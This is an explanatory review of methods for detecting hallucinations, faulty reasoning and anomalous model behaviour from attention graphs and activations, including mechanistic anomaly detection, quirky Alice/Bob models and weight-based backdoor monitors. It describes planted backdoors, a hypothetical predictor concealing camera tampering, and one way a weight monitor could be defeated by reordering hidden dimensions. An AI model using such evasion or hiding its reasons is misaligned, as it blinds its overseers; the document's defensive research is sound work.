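$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

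The first token can attend only to itself. The second divides its attention equally between the first token and itself, and the third gives 0.2 to the first, 0.3 to the second and 0.5 to itself.

The usual way to measure how well a graph holds together is through its Laplacian. Suppose for now that links have no direction. Let $W$ be the table of link weights, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with the total weight of each point's links. The Laplacian is $L = D - W$, and for any list of numbers $x$, one per point,

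$$x^\top L\,x = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

This adds up the squared differences across all the links. The total is zero if every point has the same number, so the smallest eigenvalue is always zero. The second smallest, the Fiedler value, is the smallest total possible for numbers that average zero and whose squares add up to 1. If the graph almost splits into two parts, the Fiedler value is small, because one part can have positive numbers and the other negative ones, and the few weak links between them add little to the total. If the parts are completely separate, it is zero.

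Averaging $A$ with its transpose ($A$ with rows and columns swapped) produces an undirected graph with links of weight 0.25, 0.1 and 0.15. Its Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 0.37 and 0.63, so the Fiedler value is 0.37. If the third token's two links shrink to zero, so does the Fiedler value.

### What LapEigvals computes

In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) suspected that hallucinations involve bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens. Laplacian eigenvalues reveal bottlenecks in ordinary graphs, so the researchers used these eigenvalues as inputs to a hallucination detector, LapEigvals.

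They keep the direction of the links. For each token $i$, they add up the attention it receives, which is column $i$ of the map, and divide by the number $n_i$ of nonzero entries in that column:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{u} a_{ui}$$

These averages go on the diagonal of $D$, and the Laplacian is $D - A$. Because $A$ has only zeros above its diagonal, so does the Laplacian, and the eigenvalues of such a triangular matrix are simply its diagonal entries. Each eigenvalue is therefore

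$$\lambda_i = d_i - a_{ii}$$

or the average attention a token receives minus the attention it pays to itself. For the three-token map:

| Token | Attention received | Average | Attention to itself | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.567 | 1 | −0.433 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.5 | −0.100 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last token's eigenvalue is always zero because only that token can attend to it. The first token's eigenvalue is never positive because that token can attend only to itself.

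This Laplacian has negative eigenvalues, which makes it far from the textbook version, which has none. Its eigenvalues also don't depend on which tokens supply the attention. Suppose the eighth token gives 0.4 to the first and the ninth gives 0.4 to the second. If they swapped targets, the graph's links would change, but its column totals and eigenvalues would not. So whatever LapEigvals detects, its eigenvalues are only loosely linked to bottlenecks.

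LapEigvals keeps the $k$ largest eigenvalues for every head in every layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so $k = 10$ gives 10,240 numbers, which the method compresses to 512. Binkowski and colleagues train a logistic regression on these, using labelled answers, so LapEigvals is a supervised probe.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Binkowski and colleagues tested LapEigvals on three models and six question sets, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers. They tried five values of $k$ and reported the best, which probably makes the results slightly too favourable. LapEigvals had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and question set.

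The methods it competed with make the results easier to interpret. One is the attention score from LLM-Check, which adds up the logarithms of every token's attention to itself, over all heads, and uses no labels. The second gives a probe the same sum separately for each head. The third gives a probe the largest eigenvalues of the attention map itself. Since the map is triangular, these are also just the tokens' attention to themselves. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

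| Questions | Self-attention, summed, no labels | Self-attention sum per head, probe | Largest self-attention values, probe | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| HaluEval | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| SQuAD | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

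The average AUROC rises from 0.54 in the first column to 0.80 in the second. Both use the same underlying quantity, but the probe in the second can use labels to learn which heads matter and whether a high value in each is a good or a bad sign. LapEigvals adds about 0.03 over the third column. Binkowski and colleagues conclude that the Laplacian is the crucial step. A narrower reading is that attention received from other tokens helps somewhat and labels help far more.

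### Attention sinks

A follow-up paper supports the narrower reading. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that the first term of each eigenvalue is already known as the token's sink score, the average attention the token receives from itself and the tokens after it. A LapEigvals eigenvalue is therefore a sink score minus the token's attention to itself. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its meaning would justify. The usual example is the marker that opens every text.

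Their own method, SinkProbe, leaves out the subtraction and trains a logistic regression on the highest sink scores from every head. On four models and seven datasets, it beat LapEigvals and the other attention-based detectors in the vast majority of cases. If that result holds up, a detector needs neither the subtraction nor the graph.

In almost every head, the token with the highest sink score is in the prompt, usually the opening marker. The lower a sink ranks, the more likely it is to be in the answer, especially for grade-school math problems. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz find that these lower-ranked sinks matter for detecting hallucinations.

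High attention to a token doesn't guarantee that it affects the model's output. Each token has a value vector, and a head's output is the sum of these vectors weighted by attention. A sink with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to this sum, however much attention it gets. Among the middle layers, the probe relies most on those where the head outputs of hallucinated and correct answers differ most in size. This suggests that the sinks most useful to the probe are those with large value vectors. The pattern doesn't hold in some layers, and the 2026 paper doesn't claim that sinks cause hallucinations.

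### How closely an answer is tied to its prompt

TOHA does use the arrangement of the links. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues designed it for answers and summaries that should be based on a supplied text (*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, 2025). They reason that an answer that draws little on the prompt is more likely to contain something the text doesn't support.

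Bazarova and colleagues turn an attention weight $w$ into a distance of $1 - w$, so tokens that share a lot of attention are close together. They then treat the whole prompt as one point and connect every answer token to it, directly or through other answer tokens, using the set of links with the smallest total length. This total is the topological divergence between prompt and answer. The name comes from a more general method for comparing the shapes of two sets of points, which they prove reduces to this total in this case. TOHA divides the total by the number of answer tokens.

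Suppose the first token of a two-token answer gives 0.7 of its attention to a prompt token, so its distance from the prompt is 0.3. The second gives 0.2 to a prompt token and 0.6 to the first answer token, so its distances from them are 0.8 and 0.4. The shortest set of links connecting both answer tokens to the prompt has lengths 0.3 and 0.4, and the score is their average, 0.35. If the second token instead gave 0.8 to itself and 0.1 to each of the others, its shortest link would be 0.9 and the score would rise to 0.6.

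Attention sinks complicate this interpretation. An answer token with 0.9 of its attention on the opening marker is only 0.1 away from the prompt, though it has taken nothing from the prompt's content. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz note that links to sinks are likely to appear in the shortest set. In a head dominated by the opening marker, a low score would be weak evidence of whether the answer follows from the text.

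TOHA therefore depends on choosing the right heads, which requires labelled examples. For each head, Bazarova and colleagues subtract the average score of sound answers from the average score of hallucinations. They rank the heads by this difference, try the top one, the top two and so on up to ten, and keep the number with the best AUROC on the labelled examples. The final score is the average of the chosen heads' scores. They call the method "training-free", and it does not fit any weights, but their tests used a validation set of 100 labelled examples.

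The next table compares its AUROC with the best result among eight other detectors, including EigenScore, HaloScope and perplexity. The methods that compare repeated answers sampled at most five extra answers, to keep compute similar.

| Task | Mistral-7B: TOHA | Mistral-7B: best other | Llama-2-7B: TOHA | Llama-2-7B: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers (MS MARCO) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
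| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Conversational questions (CoQA) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| One-sentence summaries (XSum) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

TOHA does very well on short answers to questions about a passage and much worse on summaries. This might be because a summary can use its source throughout and still get a fact wrong. Most of the eight detectors it was compared with used no labels, so part of TOHA's lead may come from its 100 labeled examples. A small probe trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison, but the eight don't include one.

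The choice of heads looks fairly stable. Across three datasets, the same four heads in Mistral-7B and the same three in Llama-2-7B were best at separating hallucinations from sound answers. Some of these heads also help the model copy text from its prompt, which fits the idea that they reflect how much an answer draws on its source.

### Valid and invalid proofs

In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) applied undirected attention graphs to mathematical proofs for competition problems from the MiniF2F benchmark. The proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Noël ran 454 proofs through seven models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. At each layer, he averaged the attention maps of all heads, averaged the result with its transpose, and computed the Laplacian.

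One of the statistics is the Fiedler value. The others combine the graph with the hidden states. Each eigenvector of the Laplacian assigns a number to every token. For small eigenvalues these numbers change slowly between strongly linked tokens, and for large ones they change quickly, much like low and high notes in a sound. Noël splits the hidden states into these components, $\hat X_1$ to $\hat X_N$ for $N$ tokens, and computes the high-frequency energy ratio, or HFER:

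$$\text{HFER} = \frac{\sum_{m > N/2} \lVert \hat X_m \rVert^2}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \lVert \hat X_m \rVert^2}$$

A low HFER means that tokens linked by strong attention tend to have similar hidden states. Smoothness measures much the same property by adding up the differences between the hidden states of linked tokens. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the hidden states are spread across the frequencies.

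The best statistic, layer and threshold for each model classified between 86% and 96% of the proofs correctly. Always answering "invalid" would be right 57% of the time. When Noël made all these choices on separate data, accuracy was between 83% and 86%. On most models, valid proofs had a lower HFER.

However, people wrote the 154 valid proofs in the original data, and models wrote the 300 invalid ones, so a statistic that depended only on who wrote a proof would have separated them perfectly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average HFER of valid and invalid proofs differed by 2.88 standard deviations at the first layer, almost as much as the 3.00 at the layer Noël selected. Attention in the first layer depends only on the individual tokens and their positions, so it can hardly reflect the logic of a proof. Most of the difference could come from vocabulary and style.

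Noël also changed some of the labels, because Lean can reject a sound proof for a technical reason such as a timeout. Noël examined proofs that Lean had rejected but the method had classified as valid, and relabelled 33 to 51 of them as valid, depending on the model. An audit of 51 such proofs found that about 65% had failed only on technical grounds. Every change favoured the method, and on Llama-3.1-8B the 39 changes among 454 proofs could raise its accuracy by up to 8.6 percentage points.

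Noël ran two controls for authorship. The first compared 16 model-written proofs that were sound but rejected with 16 that had real logical errors. The Fiedler value at the last layer differed by 1.30 standard deviations, but the other statistics did not differ significantly. Noël then damaged 40 human-written proofs by deleting steps or inserting the wrong lemmas, which raised HFER at the last layer by 1.10 standard deviations. These effects are substantial, but less than half the size of the main ones.

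A test of proof search avoids the authorship problem. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 proofs for each problem. Choosing one at random gave a correct proof 22.4% of the time, choosing by the model's own probability 29.8%, choosing by HFER 34.2%, and combining the two scores 37.1%. So HFER seems to add something to output probabilities for choosing among a model's own attempts. But the model's probability gave the better ranking overall, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96 for HFER, even after HFER was calibrated on 50 labelled examples.

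### A different statistic for informal mathematics

Noël repeated the analysis on 227 solutions to mathematics problems in ordinary language, using Llama-3.2-1B. The largest difference between valid and invalid reasoning fell from 3.02 standard deviations to 0.78. The best statistic was now the Fiedler value at layer 14, not HFER. A threshold on it classified 77.1% of the solutions correctly, one more solution than always giving the more common answer (76.6%). On a smaller sample with equal numbers of valid and invalid solutions, the threshold reached 68%, so the statistic carries some signal.

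Noël suggests that errors in formal proofs are local and make the hidden states rougher, whereas errors in ordinary language leave the sentences smooth but break the argument into disconnected parts. This is plausible, but Noël proposed it after seeing which statistic worked best, and tested informal mathematics on only one model. That model's largest difference on formal proofs was also in the Fiedler value, though at the first layer. A good test would be to predict which statistic will work best on a third kind of text before looking at the labels.

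Whatever causes the change, anyone who wants to monitor a new kind of reasoning needs labelled examples of it to choose the statistic as well as the layer, sign and threshold. Five statistics at each of 16 layers give 80 candidates for this small model alone, and nothing in the theory determines which to use. Even the sign can change within two layers. On Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs have lower spectral entropy than invalid ones at layer 25 but higher at layer 27.

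The change also counts against Noël's broader proposal that valid reasoning has a universal spectral signature. If there were such a signature, one would expect the same statistic to work for both kinds of mathematics. It seems more likely that each statistic detects what errors tend to look like in a particular kind of text.

### Graphs of influence

An attention map shows where a head took information from, but not whether that information changed the output. Attribution graphs are meant to show whether it did. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a method called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV).

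Zhao and colleagues first replace the feedforward part of each layer in Llama-3.1-8B with a transcoder, a network trained to produce nearly the same output while using only a few active features at a time. For each step of the model's written reasoning, they trace influence backwards from the output through these features to the input tokens, which produces a graph. They keep the parts of the graph responsible for most of the influence, for example 80%, and summarise its structure with statistics such as how many features are active and in which layers, how dense the links are, and whether a few features dominate. They add the output's probability and entropy, then train a classifier on labelled steps to learn which structures are associated with errors. Researchers can often work out what the features represent, but the classifier doesn't need that information.

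CRV had an AUROC of 0.76 on steps in Boolean logic problems, 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The best of the other methods had 0.59, 0.76 and 0.63. Probes trained on the average hidden state of each step did little better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.56. The structure of the computation seems to contain information about errors that is hard to get from an average of hidden states. But CRV would not make a good alarm, because to catch 95% of the wrong steps it would also flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues say that it takes too much computation for routine use, and present it as a research tool.

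Zhao and colleagues also found that the structural signs of error differ greatly between logic, arithmetic and word problems. Noël's work had the same difficulty, even though Zhao's method uses much more detailed information about the computation, which suggests that the problem isn't just a poor choice of statistic. Reasoning may go wrong in many ways, in which case no single graph pattern could reveal them all. But Zhao and colleagues also corrected some of the model's faulty reasoning by using their analysis to change individual features, so at least some of the signs are connected to the causes of the errors.

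The same signs of error can appear across datasets when the tasks are similar. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for a model answering questions from retrieved passages. They compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three question sets. In all three, the graphs for correct answers had longer chains of influence, denser links and less concentration on a single token, and a second model showed the same pattern. But all three sets require the model to combine facts from several passages, so they don't test whether the pattern would hold for arithmetic or logic.

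### Scores that ignore direction

Some graph statistics lose information for a purely mathematical reason. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, take an attention map and divide each column by the square root of its total. They split the resulting matrix $M$ into two parts:

$$M = \tfrac12\,(M + M^\top) + \tfrac12\,(M - M^\top)$$

Transposing $M$ reverses the direction of every link. It leaves the symmetric part unchanged and reverses the sign of the antisymmetric part. By their orientation-blindness theorem, a score has the same value for $M$ and $M^\top$ if it depends only on the singular values of $M$, or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part.

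Transposing a square matrix $M$ changes neither its singular values nor its symmetric part. The squared singular values of $M$ are the eigenvalues of $M^\top M$, and those of $M^\top$ are the eigenvalues of $MM^\top$. These two products have the same eigenvalues because $M$ is square. The symmetric part, $(M + M^\top)/2$, is the same for $M$ and $M^\top$ by definition.

Dahlem and colleagues give an example with two tokens:

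$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In $M$ the second token reads from the first, and in $M^\top$ the first reads from the second. Both matrices have singular values 1 and 0, so any score computed from singular values alone is the same for both.

The theorem covers singular-value scores and LLM-Check's attention score, which uses only the diagonal of the attention map. The same reasoning extends to Noël's statistics, because they start by averaging the attention map with its transpose. The theorem doesn't limit methods that use hidden states, such as EigenScore, EigenTrack and LLM-Check's hidden score, because hidden states contain no attention map to reverse. TOHA is also outside the theorem, because its link lengths aren't a function of singular values, but it still ignores direction because it treats links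 as undirected.

Dahlem and colleagues include LapEigvals among the affected methods and describe its graph as symmetrised, but the published recipe doesn't symmetrise it. The recipe gives eigenvalues of −0.433, −0.1 and 0 for the three-token map, and 0, 0 and −0.167 for its transpose. LapEigvals can therefore distinguish the map from its transpose, although it discards most of the information about which token attends to which.

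The theorem matters less for models that generate text from left to right than for models such as BERT, in which attention runs in both directions. In a left-to-right model, attention always runs from later tokens to earlier ones, so a monitor never has to distinguish a map from its reverse, and one could therefore recover all of $M$ from its symmetric part by doubling the entries below the diagonal.

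Dahlem and colleagues also measured how asymmetric each map is by dividing the size of the second part of $M$ by the size of the whole. This ratio measures the amount of asymmetry but not its direction. After correction for answer length, the ratio predicted hallucinations only weakly in most tests, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.63. Adding it to a probe that already had symmetric features raised the AUROC by 0.012 on average. They argue that a score that recorded direction would still need labelled examples, because the direction that signals failure can differ between datasets.

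## Can unusual activations show that an answer should not be trusted?

Most of the statistics above change before a failure, but learning which changes predict failure requires labelled failures. A monitor with a trusted reference set can do without them by treating any large departure from the set as a warning, even one that nobody foresaw. This can identify wrong answers only if the model's activations are unusual when it produces them and close to the reference set for most of its right answers.

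### The diamond in the vault

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagined a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. Someone who sees only the prediction can't tell which of these explains it.

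Christiano's proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, starts with cases where nobody tampered with anything. Researchers would explain, in terms of the model's weights, how it predicts the diamond in these cases, then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction. If it doesn't, the model has reached its usual output for an unusual reason, and the monitor raises an alarm even if nobody knows what that reason is.

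Ordinary outlier detection flags unusual inputs. Christiano wanted to find inputs that the model handles unusually, even though the inputs themselves may look ordinary. His approach depended on explaining the model's behavior, but ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding one for a large model would be impossible. Researchers have mostly used a cruder method, measuring the distance between new activations and trusted ones. This makes it harder to tell unusual handling from unusual inputs, because a new topic also changes the activations.

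Christiano suggested backdoors as a test. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Researchers know which inputs set it off, so they can easily check whether a detector works.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance is a poor measure of how unusual an example is, because some activations vary far more than others. For a single activation, it makes more sense to count how many standard deviations $\sigma$ the new value lies from the trusted mean $\mu$. For several activations that vary independently, we can square these counts, add them up and take the square root:

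$$D = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(x_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}}$$

Suppose two activations have variances of 100 and 0.01, so their standard deviations are 10 and 0.1. A shift of 10 in the first gives a distance of 1, while a shift of only 1 in the second gives a distance of 10.

Real activations are correlated, so we need directions in which they aren't. The eigenvectors $v_i$ of the trusted examples' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ are such directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of them. Applying the same recipe to these directions gives the Mahalanobis distance:

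$$D^2 = \sum_i \frac{\big(v_i^\top(x-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i} = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The two forms are equal because the inverse of $\Sigma$ has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $1/\lambda_i$. If the trusted activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the log probability density at $x$ is a constant minus $D^2/2$, so a larger distance means a less likely example.

Suppose two activations each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.9 in the direction where both rise together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 if both activations are 1 above their means, but 4.47 if one is 1 above and the other is 1 below. Each activation is equally far from its own mean in both cases, so the distance can detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

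### More dimensions than examples

The formula divides by the variance in every direction, which we estimate from the trusted examples. Once we subtract their mean, 200 examples can vary in at most 199 directions. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, at least 3,897 directions have a measured variance of zero. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, and any new example that differs even slightly from the trusted ones in one of those directions is infinitely far away.

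Ignoring these directions makes the formula work again, but it also gives all 200 trusted examples the same distance, about 14.1, unless some of them are affinely dependent. Their distances therefore can't be used to determine what range of scores is normal.

Having slightly more examples than dimensions doesn't solve the problem either. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a covariance matrix estimated from 121 examples of 100 independent numbers with variance 1 has a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.008. A harmless shift of 1 along the corresponding eigenvector would count as a distance of 11.

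One remedy is to ignore correlations and divide each activation by its own standard deviation, which requires only 4,096 variances instead of more than eight million separate entries of the covariance matrix. Another is shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance $S$ with a matrix that has the average variance $m$ in every direction:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-a)\,S + a\,m\,I$$

With $m = 1$ and $a = 0.1$, a direction with no measured variance gets a variance of 0.1, and a shift of 1 along it gives a distance of about 3.2 instead of infinity. The Ledoit–Wolf method computes $a$ from the data.

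In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) use both remedies with 200 clean examples. They measure how the last token's hidden state changes from each layer to the next, and score each change, ignoring correlations between its coordinates. They then combine these scores, one per layer and 28 to 48 per model, into a Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage. To set the threshold, they score each clean example against the other 199. They aimed for false alarms on 10% of clean inputs and got 12% to 16%. The method also applies to jailbreaks, which the next section covers.

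### Scores for clusters and batches

The Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted examples as a single cloud. If they form two equal clusters, a new example halfway between the clusters lies at the mean and has a distance of zero, even though no trusted example is near it.

The local outlier factor avoids this by using only the nearest trusted examples. It compares the new example's distance from these neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. If the new example is 4 units from its neighbours and they are about 2 units from theirs, the score is roughly 2. A score near 1 means the new example is in about as crowded a spot as its neighbours.

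The "quantum entropy" score uses a whole batch of new examples. It first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples have variance 1 in every direction. It then gives extra weight to distances along directions in which the new batch varies much more than that, because anomalies of the same kind are expected to increase the batch's variance along a shared direction.

This works best if the anomalies are common. If half of a batch has shifted by 2 in one direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 2. If only one example in a hundred has shifted, the variance rises only to 1.04, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The score needs no labels for the batch, but it can't help with the first anomaly a system receives.

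### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) was the first substantial test of these ideas on language models. Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum. Given "27 + 35 = 62", the model should answer "true" for Alice and "false" for Bob. Given "27 + 35 = 85", it should answer "false" for both, so Bob's rule sometimes gives the correct answer.

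They made 96 of these "quirky" models from twelve tasks and eight base models. They fitted the detector only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, then tested whether it could distinguish Bob from Alice on the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

To build the detector, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict Alice's answers, then computed the Mahalanobis distance using the probes' outputs rather than the hidden states themselves. This left one number per layer, so there were far more examples than dimensions. With the best probes, the average AUROC was 0.95. It was close to 1 on most tasks, but with one common type of probe it was only 0.83 on science questions and 0.78 on questions about who wrote a book. The detector needed no examples of Bob, but its best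 versions did need correct answers to Alice's easy questions.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 could still have made a poor alarm. Suppose Alice's easy questions score about 1, her hard questions about 5 and Bob's hard questions about 8. The AUROC is perfect, but any threshold based on the easy questions would flag Alice's hard ones too. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind these experiments, showed in its *mad research update* that the problem isn't just hypothetical. It plotted the activations for questions about city populations and found that Alice's hard questions were clearly separate from her easy ones.

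The update also points out that a detector could get a perfect score by detecting the name rather than an unusual way of answering, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob".

### A harder version of the test

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with sixteen "Alice-like" and sixteen "Bob-like" ones. The trusted examples were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test examples were hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. With Mistral 7B and the Mahalanobis distance, detection improved on only one task and often became much worse. This suggests that the earlier detectors were partly detecting the name.

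They then tried a wide range of detectors on Mistral 7B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Quantum entropy had the best average AUROC, 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. These averages hide a large difference between tasks:

| Question | Bob's rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this result correct? (four kinds of arithmetic) | Add one to the first digit of the true result | 1.00 | 1.00 |
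| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is it east of Greenwich? | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Is this city's population above a given figure? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a word like "not"? | 0.57 | 0.81 |
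| Is this the answer to a science question? | Does the accompanying text contain it? | 0.39 | 0.64 |

Llama's average somewhat understates the detector's performance because it includes three tasks (hemispheres, sentence pairs and science) on which Llama hadn't properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. Without them, the average is 0.90. But five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic, and the detector's AUROC is 1.00 on all five. On city populations, Llama did learn Bob's rule, and the detector was still close to chance.

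Another problem with the science questions was that more than 99% of the statements in the trusted set were true, while more than 99% of those in the test set were false, so almost every test example was unusual in a way that had nothing to do with Bob. But the population questions had a similar imbalance, and quantum entropy still separated Alice from Bob perfectly on Mistral.

Quantum entropy also had the advantage of using the unlabelled test questions. Among scores that used only the trusted set, the local outlier factor averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama, and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 and 0.74. In an earlier round of tests on Mistral, EleutherAI restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions in which the trusted activations vary most. This lowered the average from 0.87 to 0.80, so some of the useful information was probably in the low-variance directions that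 are hardest to estimate.

More elaborate features hardly helped. Johnston and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features of which only a few are active at once, and counted the features that had never been active on trusted examples. On Llama, this method had an average AUROC of 0.74, the same as the Mahalanobis distance. The two methods also succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.99 between their AUROCs. Measuring how much the model's answer shifted when the same question was asked slightly differently was no better than guessing.

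Attribution patching was closer to Christiano's idea. It estimates how much the model's answer would change if a researcher replaced part of its activations with their average, so it measures how the model uses its activations and not just what they are. With the local outlier factor, it had an AUROC of 0.96 for sentence pairs on Mistral, compared with 0.51 for the same score on raw activations. But its average AUROC on Llama was slightly lower than that of raw activations, and combining the two didn't help. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that use activations alone.

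What best explained the results was how far apart the hidden states for Alice and Bob were. In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, the researchers divided the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Detection generally worked when $S$ was large and failed when it was small. But calculating $S$ requires knowing which examples are Bob's. The researchers looked for a substitute that could be calculated without knowing this, but the variance of the model's outputs explained only about a fifth of the variation in $S$. So someone with only trusted examples has no good way to tell whether the detector will work.

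EleutherAI was discouraged that the detectors did not reliably flag a model's clearly abnormal behavior, and gave the work a lower priority. Johnston and colleagues still see a possible use in low-stakes settings, where missing some anomalies is acceptable. The more capable model was also harder to monitor, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Using the weights to choose what to monitor

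Small changes can disappear among thousands of directions, so it would help to know in advance which directions matter. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, get them from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing base model. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and find the directions in which the difference affects the activations most:

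$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Here $\sigma_i$ measures how strong a change is, and $u_i$ is the direction in which it pushes the layer's output. The monitor uses the 20 strongest directions from each of two weight matrices per layer, one in the attention part and one in the feedforward part. It processes ordinary conversations, measures how closely each token's activations align with each direction, and records the highest and lowest values. It flags any later input that produces a value outside one of these ranges, then widens the range to include that value.

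This rule comes with an estimate of how often it will raise false alarms. If $n$ ordinary inputs come from the same source, the latest is as likely as any other to have the highest value in a given direction, so its chance of setting a new record is $1/n$. The same is true of the lowest value. With $t$ directions,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}$$

A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the limit is about 5% after 50,000 inputs. In the backdoor tests, the actual rate was below 1%. The limit no longer holds if users start asking about new topics.

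Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine ways of planting backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. For eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the model's responses to prompts with a trigger. For the ninth, it flagged 67%. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were common in the ordinary conversations, so the monitor had already recorded their effects as normal. But with rarer trigger words the rate was still only 70%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

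The method needs the base model's weights, which aren't always available. When Zhong and Raghunathan used only the fine-tuned model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and nearly random for others. Someone who knows about the method could also defeat it by reordering the model's hidden dimensions so the two sets of weights no longer line up, although that would leave other traces. The method also covers only behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. If the base model had already learned a false fact, there is no reason to expect the method to flag it.

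### Unusual but right, familiar but wrong

All these results measure how well a detector finds Bob, a trigger or some other known change in behaviour, not how well it finds wrong answers. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, Bob's answers counted as anomalies even when they were correct. With quantum entropy on Llama, the AUROC was 0.81 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.77 where they disagree. Flagging Bob's correct answers is a success for Christiano's purposes, since an answer that is right for an unusual reason deserves attention, but it is a false alarm for someone who only wants to catch errors.

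The tests also count Alice's answers as normal even when they are wrong, so a detector that flagged her honest mistakes would have scored worse. Her hard questions were difficult enough for this to matter, since the best probe trained on correct answers in Mallen and colleagues' study had an average AUROC of 0.87 on them.

Christiano expected harmless novelty to cause false alarms. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. If a thief then appears and the AI stops the theft with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the monitor may flag the defence as it would flag camera tampering. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, thought that in important cases we typically want an AI to act for unusual reasons. Christiano sketched a possible solution for a vault with a pressure plate as well as cameras. If the diamond is safe, that one fact makes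 both sensors look normal, whereas a thief has to fool each of them separately. But ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a workable definition of an explanation.

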